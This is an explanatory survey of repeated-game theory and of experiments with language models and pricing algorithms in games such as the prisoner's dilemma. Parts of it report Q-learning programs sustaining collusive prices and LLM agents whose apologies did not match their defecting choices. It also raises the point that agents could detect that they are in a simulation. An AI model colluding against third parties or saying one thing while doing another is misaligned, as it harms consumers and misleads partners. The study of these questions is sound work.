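With only two signals, a defection by either player has the same effect, so the players cannot tell from a bad signal which of them to blame, and both have to suffer. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin proved in 1994 that patient players can come as close as they like to full cooperation if the signals distinguish one player's deviations from another's and each player's possible deviations affect the signals in different ways. For two players with two actions each, this takes at least three signals.

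Suppose the signals in the standard game are "A is suspect", "B is suspect" and "neither". When both players cooperate, each comes under suspicion 10 per cent of the time, and a player that defects raises its own chance to 20 per cent. As before, a suspect has to lose 20 to make defection unprofitable, but now the other player can gain what the suspect loses. Players that cooperate come under suspicion equally often, so the transfers cancel out on average. At a δ of 0.9999, a loss of 20 today is equivalent to losing only 0.002 a round over the whole future. Patient players can therefore settle just below 3 each, which leaves enough room to favour one or the other without reducing their combined payoff.

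Players can sometimes compensate for a poor signal by choosing a pattern of play that is easier to monitor. Suppose two players of the standard game have the signal from the example by Hörner and colleagues, and take turns exploiting each other. If A defects when it is A's turn to be the victim, both players defect and the chance of a good signal drops from 80 to 10 per cent. Only A is tempted to break the rule in that round, so the players can hold a bad signal against A alone, and A can make up for it by taking extra turns as the victim. Patient players can average close to 2.5 each this way, whereas punishing each other for failed cooperation would leave them with 1.

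### A limit on every strategy

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, proved a bound that applies to every Nash equilibrium, whether the signals are public or private:

gain from deviating ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance].

Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the signals. For each possible signal, the difference between its probabilities with and without the deviation is squared and divided by its probability without the deviation, and detectability is the sum of these values. The payoff variance measures how much the player's payoff varies from round to round in equilibrium. All three quantities are averages over the whole game, with later rounds counting for less.

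Suppose a deviation gains 2, payoffs have a variance of 1, and a good signal is 90 per cent likely after cooperation and 80 per cent likely after defection. Detectability is then

(0.9 − 0.8)²/0.9 + (0.1 − 0.2)²/0.1 ≈ 0.11.

The bound requires δ/(1 − δ) to be at least 36, so δ must be at least 0.973. The next table varies only the quality of the signal.

| Chance of a good signal after defection | Detectability | Lowest δ that satisfies the bound |
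|---|---|---|
| 89% | 0.001 | 0.9997 |
| 80% | 0.11 | 0.973 |
| 50% | 1.78 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 7.11 | 0.36 |

Meeting the bound is necessary for cooperation but not sufficient. In the standard game, steady cooperation requires a δ of 0.5 even when players see everything, so a δ of 0.36 would not be enough. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's example of a prisoner's dilemma with frequent moves, full cooperation gives a payoff of 1. Reaching 0.9 requires a ratio of detectability to 1 − δ of at least 2, but their proof that 0.9 is achievable requires a ratio of about 340.

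The variance term explains why noisy monitoring rules out perfect cooperation. If both players got 3 in every round whatever the signals showed, the variance would be zero and the bound would require the gain from deviating to be zero too. If the players always either both cooperate or both defect, they must spend at least a share (1 − δ)/(δ × detectability) of the game in mutual defection, with later rounds again counting for less. With a detectability of 0.11, this share is the whole game at a δ of 0.9, 9 per cent at 0.99 and 0.9 per cent at 0.999.

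Earlier bounds grew in proportion to 1/(1 − δ), which is 100 when δ is 0.99. Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound grows roughly with the square root of that, which is 10. A strategy can create a strong incentive in one round by making everything afterwards depend on it, but future payoffs can vary only so much, so incentives in other rounds have to be weaker. Their bound is tighter because it averages incentives over the whole game.

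They also prove a partial converse for games in which the signals are public, each player's action has its own independent signal, and no signal is extremely rare. In these games, players can approach any feasible payoffs better than those of the single-round equilibrium once detectability is large enough relative to 1 − δ. Unlike the 1994 theorem, which holds the signals fixed as patience grows, this result allows both to change together.

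### Why faster moves may not help

An agent that moves more often has a higher δ per move, which earlier seemed to make nearly every threshold easy to reach, but each move may also reveal less. Suppose two agents move once a day, with a δ of 0.99 and a daily signal with a detectability of 0.11. The term δ/(1 − δ) × detectability in the bound is then about 11.

If the agents instead move 100 times a day while the same information arrives gradually, their δ per move rises to about 0.9999, which makes δ/(1 − δ) about 100 times larger. But the detectability of a deviation in a single move falls to about 0.0011, so the product is still about 11 and the bound is no easier to meet.

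Faster moves help sustain cooperation if each one produces fresh evidence. Two programs that read a complete log of each other's actions learn as much from a move that takes a millisecond as from one that takes a day. If they must infer each other's behaviour from a slow, noisy outcome such as a market price, acting faster gives them more chances to deviate before the evidence accumulates.

### When each agent sees something different

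Private signals create another difficulty, because a player doesn't know what the other has seen. If errors are independent, a player who trusts the other to cooperate will dismiss a bad signal as an error. Jehiel and Samuelson point out in *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation* (2023) that this prevents strategies like grim trigger from working, however precise the signals are.

Theorists have found several ways round this. George Mailath and Stephen Morris proved a folk theorem for signals that are almost public, where a player who sees a bad signal can expect the other to have seen one too. Tadashi Sekiguchi instead had players randomise at the start between grim trigger and always defecting, which gives each a reason to take bad signals seriously.

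In the standard game at a δ of 0.52, for example, a player is indifferent between those two strategies if the other uses grim trigger with a probability of about 86 per cent. If 1 per cent of signals are wrong, a bad signal in the first round raises the probability that the other is a constant defector from 14 to 94 per cent, and punishing makes sense. (This ignores the small effect of errors on payoffs.)

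Greater patience makes this harder. At a δ of 0.9, a player is willing to cooperate even if there is only a 6 per cent chance that the other uses grim trigger, so a mixture that left it indifferent would consist almost entirely of defectors. Very patient players can solve this by splitting the game into several interleaved games. At a δ of 0.99, they could split it into 65 games and play each one every 65th round, which lowers the effective δ in each to 0.52.

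A different method, due to Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki and to Michele Piccione, makes beliefs irrelevant. For example, at a δ of 0.9, a player of the standard game could start by cooperating and switch to defecting with a probability of 11 per cent each time it sees a defection. While defecting, it would switch back with a probability of about 6 per cent each time it sees cooperation.

With perfect monitoring, the opponent's average future payoff is 3 while this player is cooperating and 1 while it is defecting, whatever the opponent does. The opponent therefore does not need to guess what the player has seen. If monitoring errors are rare, slightly different probabilities have the same effect. However, each player is always indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so it has no positive reason to follow the strategy. The indifference also requires an exact value of δ, which Blackwell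 equilibrium does not allow.

These constructions need nearly perfect signals. When signals are poorer, players can instead review each other's play over many rounds. With the 90 and 80 per cent signals, a cooperator produces about 90 good signals in 100 rounds and a defector about 80, and these counts typically vary by only 3 or 4. But a player who learns halfway through a review that it has already passed or failed may stop cooperating. Hitoshi Matsushima and Yuichi Yamamoto avoided this by assuming independent signals, from which a player can't tell how its own review is going. Takuo Sugaya extended the folk theorem to correlated signals.

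In Jehiel and Samuelson's own model, cooperation results from a mistake. Players learn about opponents from records of past games, which show actions but not the private signals behind them. They sort past situations into a few classes, such as those with no defection so far and those with at least one. In one small example, players in the record cooperated 62.5% of the time in the first class and 25% of the time in the second.

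A player who mistakes these averages for its opponent's rule expects that defecting will make the opponent much more likely to defect, even if the opponent is unlikely to notice. That belief can sustain cooperation. AI agents that learn from logs of other agents' behaviour could make the same mistake, and might cooperate less if they modelled one another more accurately.

Agents can also share what they see. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) considers players who observe and talk to only their neighbours in a network. A folk theorem holds if and only if the network stays connected when any one player is removed. A ring meets this condition but a line does not, because every message between its two halves goes through a single player, who may have reasons not to pass it on.

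### Large groups

Monitoring gets harder as a group grows if its members see only a total. Suppose each of n agents can contribute to a common project. A contributor gives up 1 to produce 3, which the group shares equally, so an agent in a large group gains almost 1 by not contributing. The agents see only a count of contributions, and each agent's action has a 10 per cent chance of being counted wrongly.

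One agent's defection then has a detectability of about 7.1/n. If payoffs have a variance of 1, the bound requires δ to be at least 0.993 for a thousand agents and 0.999993 for a million.

Sugaya and Wolitzky, in *Repeated games with many players*, express the general limit in terms of channel capacity, the most information that the signals can carry about the players' actions. When each player's behaviour is subject to its own noise, cooperation is impossible if the capacity per player is much smaller than the discount rate. The conditions for cooperation are far stricter if players' payoffs can move only along a single line, as when every punishment hits all players together. Keeping a separate activity log for each agent could hold the capacity per player constant as the number of agents grew, while a single total would provide less and less information per agent.

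*An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pai, Roth and Ullman, 2018) reaches a similar conclusion using differential privacy, a standard computer scientists developed to protect individuals in databases. Signals meet it if a change in any one player's action hardly alters the probability of any signal. Deviating then hardly changes a player's chance of being punished. If the protection is strong enough for a given δ, every equilibrium of the repeated game has players playing close to an equilibrium of the single-round game in every round.

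This result does little to rule out the thermostat trap. In a room where a hundred prisoners set their dials to 99, one prisoner can lower the temperature by only 0.69 degrees, about 1 per cent of the 70-degree range. Setting 99 is therefore close to an equilibrium of a single round, and prisoners who ignored such small gains could keep doing it without any threat of punishment. Anonymity is a much greater danger to cooperation in the project example, where each agent can save nearly the whole cost of its contribution by not contributing.

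Noise makes the trap harder to sustain for prisoners who care about small gains. Suppose the weather also changes the temperature at random, with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and the prisoners see only the resulting temperature. By Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound, any rule that has everyone switching between 99 and 100 then needs a δ of at least about 0.99, compared with 0.70 for Taylor's rule when the prisoners see every dial. This minimum is almost the same for a thousand prisoners, because each prisoner's gain from deviating shrinks along with their effect on the temperature.

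### Testing before punishing

Even agents that see every action may be unable to tell whether the others are keeping an agreement. Suppose two agents agree that each will use a shared resource in half the rounds, chosen at random. Seeing an agent use the resource once then doesn't show whether it is keeping the agreement.

*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) shows how agents could use statistical tests in this situation. The other players keep a score for each player, starting at 1. Every round, they multiply it by the share of rounds so far in which the player has chosen its latest action, divided by the agreed share for that action. A small adjustment makes the first rounds workable. An honest player's score has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40, even in an endless game. If two players switch permanently to punishment when either score reaches 40, they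 therefore have at least a 95 per cent chance of never doing so by mistake.

An agent that used the resource in every round would reach a score of 40 in the ninth round. One that used it 60 per cent of the time would typically take about 300 rounds. Deterrence requires more patience when detection is delayed. If a δ of 0.5 would be enough with immediate detection, a delay of 9 rounds raises the requirement to about 0.93, and a delay of 300 rounds to about 0.998.

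This test improves greatly on ordinary grim trigger, which misread actions will eventually set off. But Capitaine and colleagues could guarantee quick detection only of players that deviate in the same way throughout. The score depends on the whole history, so an agent could behave honestly for a long time and then cheat without being detected quickly.

In the second method, the players divide the game into blocks and check each block separately. This handles every kind of deviation and gives an approximate version of subgame perfection, but each block brings a new risk of a false alarm. If that risk is 1 per cent per block, honest players have an even chance of starting a permanent punishment within 69 blocks, and in an endless game they are certain to start one eventually. Indestructible agents would therefore want to combine block tests with temporary punishments.

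### Agents that read or simulate one another

Software offers a more direct solution, because an agent may be able to inspect another's code before acting. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term program equilibrium in 2004 for an equilibrium of a game in which each player submits a program that can read the others before choosing an action. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate even in a single round, without the threat of later punishment, and neither can gain by submitting a different one.

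*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that this arrangement is fragile, because two programs that differ by a few irrelevant characters will defect against each other. A program could instead cooperate when it can prove that the other program will cooperate, but proving anything about a large neural network may be impossible.

Simulation avoids the need for a proof. One program that uses it cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its move. Two of these programs simulate each other in a nested chain until one simulated copy cooperates unconditionally, and then every program in the chain cooperates. With ε at 5 per cent, a program that always defected against one of them in the standard game would average 1.2, instead of the 3 it would get by cooperating.

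With three or more players, the number of simulations can grow without limit, because each program has to run several others. Simulation also brings back the problem of blame, because a program that sees player 2 defect in a simulation may not know whether player 2 cheated or was punishing player 3. Cooper and colleagues solve both problems with a shared sequence of random numbers that coordinates the simulations, and prove a folk theorem for such programs. Without shared randomness, programs that rely on simulation cannot sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

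In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) have the agents jointly watch a simulation of their own interaction. If there is only one simulation, agents who have seen it know that they are in the real world, where nobody can respond to what they do, so they defect. But if the simulated agents also watch a simulation, and so on, with a small chance at each level that the chain stops, no agent can tell whether it is real. Each agent then has to consider that the agents one level above may be watching and may respond to what it does.

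Kovarik and colleagues prove that this single real interaction is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game. The probability of running another simulation replaces δ, so grim trigger supports cooperation in the standard game if that probability is at least one half. Agents that don't care about the future could therefore cooperate, as long as they cannot distinguish a simulation from reality. Kovarik and colleagues acknowledge that a capable agent might find a test that detects the simulation.

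Agents can also misjudge one another when they read each other's code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave 12 language models the code of 239 strategies and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84 per cent when they scrambled every name in the code. The models were less accurate about strategies that randomise. If two cooperative agents each independently judged the other correctly 88 per cent of the time and defected otherwise, both would cooperate only 77 per cent of the time. Newer models may well read code more reliably.

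Transparency can support bad outcomes just as well as good ones, because the folk theorem holds again in both settings. Under joint simulation, one agent can demand to exploit the other whenever the number of simulations below them is a multiple of ten. If each further simulation has a 99 per cent chance of occurring, the victim in the standard game averages about 2.7 and the exploiter about 3.2. The victim accepts because it would get 1 if it refused.

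The thermostat trap becomes easier to sustain. Suppose each of the hundred prisoners submits a program that sets its dial to 99 degrees if all the programs are identical and to 100 otherwise. A prisoner who submits any other program faces 99 dials at 100 degrees and can lower the temperature only to 99.3 degrees. The trap therefore holds even in a single round, so it doesn't depend on the prisoners being patient.

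Kovarik and colleagues expect agents to join a simulation only if it leaves all of them better off than the equilibrium they would otherwise play. Agents that are free to refuse would then avoid the worst outcomes. An agent would have much less protection if its rivals already had its code and could base their behaviour on it.

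## How AI agents play repeated games

Most tests of AI agents in repeated games use language models. Researchers give a model the payoffs and the history of play as text and ask for its next move. The usual game is the prisoner's dilemma, often with the standard payoffs. In these tests, cooperation depends more on which model is playing than on how long the game is likely to last.

### Responses to a shorter or longer future

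In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models in tournaments of the standard game against ten classic strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Each match had a 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, and the models knew the chance. These chances correspond to a δ of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25, so steady cooperation can be an equilibrium in the first two cases but not in the third. No match lasted more than 30 rounds.

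| Chance that the match ends | Gemini 2.5 Flash: all moves cooperative | Gemini 2.5 Flash: cooperated after being exploited | GPT-4o mini: all moves cooperative | GPT-4o mini: cooperated after being exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 3.4% | 88% | 15.5% |
| 25% | 77% | 1.7% | 87% | 18.5% |
| 75% | 2% | 0% | 96% | 16.7% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash became more ruthless as the chance of the game ending rose, as the theory predicts. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini became slightly more forgiving when that chance rose from 10 to 25 per cent, and the rate at which it cooperated after exploiting its opponent rose from 33 to 56 per cent. When the chance was 75 per cent, it cooperated almost always, although the figure for its forgiveness at that level is based on only about six decisions.

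The models also had to explain their moves. In a sample from the tournament with the shortest matches, 146 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 148 explanations mentioned how long the game might last, compared with 3 of GPT-4o mini's 10. Strategies that scored well gained copies between the five phases of each tournament. In the tournament with the shortest matches, Gemini 2.5 Flash grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, and GPT-4o mini had none left. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

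Other models hardly responded to the chance of another round. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) took an experiment that Dal Bó had run on students and repeated it with six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The students had cooperated more each time the chance of another round rose, from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75. The models cooperated on average 33 per cent of the time when the chance was 0, and 38 per cent when it was 0.5 or 0.75. When the prompt said that the game would last exactly one round, they cooperated only 16 per cent of the time, even though this is the same game as one with a zero chance of another round. Mentioning a continuation probability, even zero, seems to have encouraged them to cooperate.

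Cooperation rates also varied widely between models. With a 0.75 chance of another round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated 99 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 37 per cent, and the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 less than 5 per cent. Cooperation was an equilibrium in that game, and it was worth trying even if a player saw only a 31 per cent chance that the other would use grim trigger. So o1 and DeepSeek-R1 played as if their opponents were very unlikely to cooperate or as if the game had a single round.

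*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared games against a fixed opponent with games against changing opponents. People cooperated more with a fixed opponent, as they should if they care about retaliation, while the five open models in the study cooperated slightly less.

### How quickly models end a feud

In an endless game, what a model does after a defection matters more than how it opens. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's final tournament, three language models played one another, a random player and a strategy that tries to infer its opponent's rule. Matches had a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round. The table shows how often each model cooperated after each outcome of the previous round.

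| Model | After mutual cooperation | After being exploited | After exploiting the other | After mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 98.7% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.2% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 15.1% |

All three models cooperated in more than 92 per cent of their moves, so they look much alike in these short matches. They would look very different if each played a copy of itself forever, kept to these rates and reacted only to the previous round.

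| Model | Average run of mutual cooperation | Average time to restore it | Long-run payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 39 rounds | 3 rounds | 2.95 |
| GPT-4o mini | 125 rounds | 12 rounds | 2.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63 rounds | 49 rounds | 2.30 |

Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash would keep cooperating for longer than two copies of Claude 3 Haiku, but once cooperation broke down, they would need 49 rounds to restore it. Their payoff would be close to the 2.25 that two tit-for-tat players get when they sometimes misread each other's moves. A match that lasts ten rounds on average would rarely show this.

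Claude 3 Haiku has the opposite weakness. At the same rates, it would cooperate about half the time with an opponent that always defected. That opponent would average 3.06 per round, slightly more than it would get from mutual cooperation. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same opponent would average 1.57.

These projections are illustrations, not forecasts. The rates combine play against several kinds of opponent, including a random player that nobody gains by forgiving, and the models could see up to 20 past moves. How often the models forgave also depended on their opponents. When Payne and Alloui-Cros kept adding random players to another tournament, Gemini 2.5 Flash returned to cooperation after 11 per cent of exploitations, compared with 3.4 per cent otherwise, and GPT-4o mini after 23 per cent, compared with 15.5 per cent.

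An opponent that changes strategy to end a feud needs the model to detect the change. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), language models did as well as tit-for-tat or better against 240 classical strategies. But the models adapted more slowly than people when the opponent's strategy changed in the middle of a game.

### When longer memories reduce cooperation

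Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, studied much longer games. Agents running on the same model played each other in four games:

- the prisoner's dilemma;
- a public goods game, in which three players can contribute to a pot that they all share;
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the return;
- the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and the lower one earns a bonus.

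The agents knew that each round had a 0.99 chance of leading to another, and games could run for up to 500 rounds. The researchers varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80.

Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The table gives some of the results.

| Model and game | 2 past rounds visible | 10 visible | 80 visible |
|---|---|---|---|
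| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| Mistral-7B, prisoner's dilemma | 97% | 96% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 75% | 23% | 4% |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 51% | 32% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The prisoner's dilemma was the most stable of the four games. Five of the seven models cooperated in practically every round once they could see at least one earlier round.

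Folk theorems do not predict this decline, because a player with a long memory can always ignore what it doesn't need. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models fail to do so. A stray defection provokes retaliation, and a long history keeps both visible to the agents for many rounds. A short history soon drops them, which has much the same effect as the amnesties described earlier.

Two further tests support this explanation. In the first, agents playing the trust game still saw 80 rounds of history, but 78 of them were replaced with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation largely recovered, so the agents were reacting to the content of the history, not its length. The second test paired agents that saw 2 rounds with agents that saw 80. With Llama-4-Scout, the agent that saw 2 rounds cooperated 28 percentage points more often than its partner.

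Asking the models to reason before each move often made the problem worse. The effect on Llama-3.3-70B was largest in a game where it cooperated in every round when it answered directly and in 7 per cent of rounds when it reasoned first. As histories grew longer, the models' reasoning contained about as many words about suspicion but fewer about trust and mutual benefit.

Liu and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. When it could see 80 rounds, its cooperation rose to almost 100 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma, public goods and trust games, and from 17 to 96 per cent in the traveler's dilemma. However, 98 per cent of the training examples ended in a cooperative move, so the model may partly have learned simply to cooperate, and agents trained this way might be easy to exploit.

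### Differences between developers and generations

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) makes the widest comparison of models, testing 25 from seven developers in 38 games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models knew this, so backward induction predicts constant defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The models behaved much more alike in games of pure competition or coordination.

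The gap between those two models is partly due to their different opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, while GPT-5 Nano also played against other language models. Comparisons among the smaller models are fairer. Cooperation fell among OpenAI's small models, from 50 per cent for GPT-4o mini to 6 per cent for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, but rose among Google's Flash models, from 8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 57 per cent for Gemini 3.

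An AI agent that existed indefinitely would probably change models over time. Its rivals could spend years learning what to expect from it, and an upgrade could then make those expectations wrong. Analyses of repeated games usually assume that each player has one strategy for the whole game, so they leave out this kind of change.

The final round helps show why a model cooperates, because nobody can punish a defection there. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its moves through round 9 and never in round 10, which suggests that it had cooperated for the sake of later rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round 10. It may value cooperation for its own sake, or it may not apply backward induction to this choice, and Affonso's data don't distinguish between these explanations. In an endless game, the two models could behave alike if both expected retaliation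 for defecting.

The agents may also differ in how they respond to defection. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 93 per cent of rounds after its opponent cooperated and in 4.5 per cent after its opponent defected, which resembles tit-for-tat. Gemini 3 Flash was closer to grim trigger, with rates of 84 and 0.3 per cent respectively. At those rates, Claude Opus 4.6 would cooperate with a constant defector about once every 22 rounds, and Gemini 3 Flash about once every 330. However, some opponents were programmed always to defect, so a low rate of cooperation after defection may reflect good judgment about them.

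Affonso also found that one model, Llama 3.3 70B, reversed the usual pattern and cooperated more often after a defection (22 per cent) than after cooperation (14 per cent). An opponent that discovered this would have a reason to defect. The most capable models played each combination of game and opponent only once, so their individual figures are imprecise.

### Repetition compared with other mechanisms

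*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares how well repetition and other arrangements support cooperation. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash in the same four kinds of game as Liu and colleagues. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average payoff | After simulated selection |
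|---|---|---|
| A single round | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner, with a 0.8 chance of another round | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners whose past moves are visible | 0.32 | – |
| The same, with the records of their past partners too | 0.23 | – |
| A mediator that plays for those who delegate to it | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts with payments that depend on what players do | 0.80 | 1.00 |

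In single-round games, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. Repetition restored more than half of the possible gain, and the models often explained their cooperation by its effect on their partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, changing the chance of another round between 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 made little difference. Zheng and colleagues also found that models were insensitive to this chance.

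In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often lost payoffs by defecting in the first round, even though they would meet the same partners again.

Mediation and contracts did better, but mediation needs an outside party that players trust to follow its published plan, and contracts need one to enforce payments. Indestructible agents with no authority above them could rely only on repetition and reputation. Tewolde and colleagues prove that everyone defecting remains an equilibrium even with mediators or contracts.

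In the simulation, selection made the models that earned more become more common, while the others dwindled. This raised the payoff from repetition to 0.99, partly by removing bad partners. The result is less encouraging for agents that cannot be eliminated, because the same improvement would require the bad partners to change how they play.

### Noise, punishment and apologies

Few experiments introduce the errors that start feuds. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) adds noisy actions to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) corrupts some of the public reports in a repeated stag hunt, a game in which joining a common effort gives the highest payoff if enough others join and the lowest if they don't.

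*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) replaces direct observation with gossip. A donor can pay a cost to give another agent a larger benefit, and the recipient publicly reports what the donor did. If reports are truthful, cooperation can be an equilibrium when δ is at least the cost divided by the benefit, which is one third when the benefit is three times the cost. These studies use different games and kinds of error, so it is hard to tell from them how an AI agent's forgiveness changes as errors become more common. Experiments have measured this directly in people.

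There is also little evidence on costly punishment. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Qwen 2.5 models in a public goods game with four players and ten rounds. In one version, players could pay to punish others after seeing their contributions, which raises contributions among people. It did not increase cooperation among the models, and they did not retaliate from one round to the next. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but they did not defect in the last round when it had one. Teo concludes that they responded to the general type of game without working out its incentives.

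Language models can also talk, which might help them end a conflict. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), agents could apologise and pay compensation after defecting. Some agents wrote about repairing trust while recommending the option that counted as defection, and at least one of them had also paid compensation. They may have been trying to persuade, misread the payoffs, or written messages that did not match their choices. Whatever the reason, a partner could not safely treat such an apology as a promise to cooperate.

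### Pricing programs that seemed to punish

Language models play these games with habits learned from human writing. Simpler learning programs start without such habits, and economists have studied them for longer. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues had pairs of Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program estimated the long-run profit from each action in each situation and gradually stopped experimenting.

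Two pricing programs studied by Calvano and colleagues settled on prices well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other for a single period, the other cut its price too, and both then returned to high prices. The researchers interpreted this as a learned scheme of reward and punishment, much like those in the folk theorem.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and found the same pattern. In 98 per cent of pairs, prices returned to their earlier path, after about five periods on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then stopped the programs from learning and tested whether the threat of punishment was what kept prices high.

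In 960 pairs, a forced price rise led to the same price cut as an undercut did. This response could still be punishment, since a rule could punish any deviation. The stronger evidence against punishment is that programs could have profited by deviating. A single-period undercut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, but a program that chose its best response to its partner's fixed behaviour would have earned 17.5 per cent more on average. In all but one pair, at least one program could have gained by changing its behaviour.

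The high prices also depended on the programs having trained together. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, programs that had trained together averaged 0.67, while pairs from different training runs averaged 0.13. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that high prices lasted because the programs never tried the profitable deviations. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) offers a theoretical account in which Q-learning firms lock in high prices once they stop experimenting.

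It is unclear how much this matters for real markets, because there is little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices, according to the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025). For repeated games in general, the result shows that a pattern of play can be stable without credible threats. The same mechanism could keep agents in a harmful pattern that any of them would gain by leaving. In the thermostat simulation described earlier, the learners kept trying new strategies and all ended at 30 degrees. Learners that stopped experimenting too soon might stay at a higher temperature.

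### What the experiments leave out

Most of the games are short. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (November 2026) still used games of 30 rounds, without telling the model when they would end. Even the games in *The Memory Curse*, which ran for up to 500 rounds, were too short to show what happens when one move in 10,000 goes wrong.

The models have also learned about the prisoner's dilemma from their training data. In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o identified the game although the prompt did not name it. The researchers then reversed the payoffs, so that mutual cooperation brought three years in prison and mutual defection only one. When asked to reason first, GPT-4o still opened with cooperation 65 per cent of the time, and a Mistral model did so 85 per cent. Some of the cooperation in other experiments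 may likewise come from advice about the game in the models' training data.

The stakes are usually points in a prompt, with no consequences for the models outside the game. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) multiplied all the payoffs in a ten-round game by 0.1, 1 or 10. Scaling the payoffs this way leaves the equilibria unchanged, but it affected how much the three models cooperated, as did switching between English and Vietnamese.

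Technical faults can also be mistaken for strategy. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, found that a limit on answer length had caused some models to return nothing, and that their software had silently replaced the missing answers with fixed moves. After they removed these moves, cooperation was 89 to 95 per cent in a 15-round version of the standard game in which the models could make promises.

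None of these experiments tested indestructible agents. In most of them, agents could do nothing harsher than defect, so the results provide little evidence about chronic punishment. In the tournaments that Payne and Alloui-Cros ran, unsuccessful players disappeared. Researchers could test the effect of indestructibility more directly by having language models play the game that McBride and Skaperdas gave to students, once with losers dropping out for good and once with losers returning at full strength, and comparing how often the models choose to fight.
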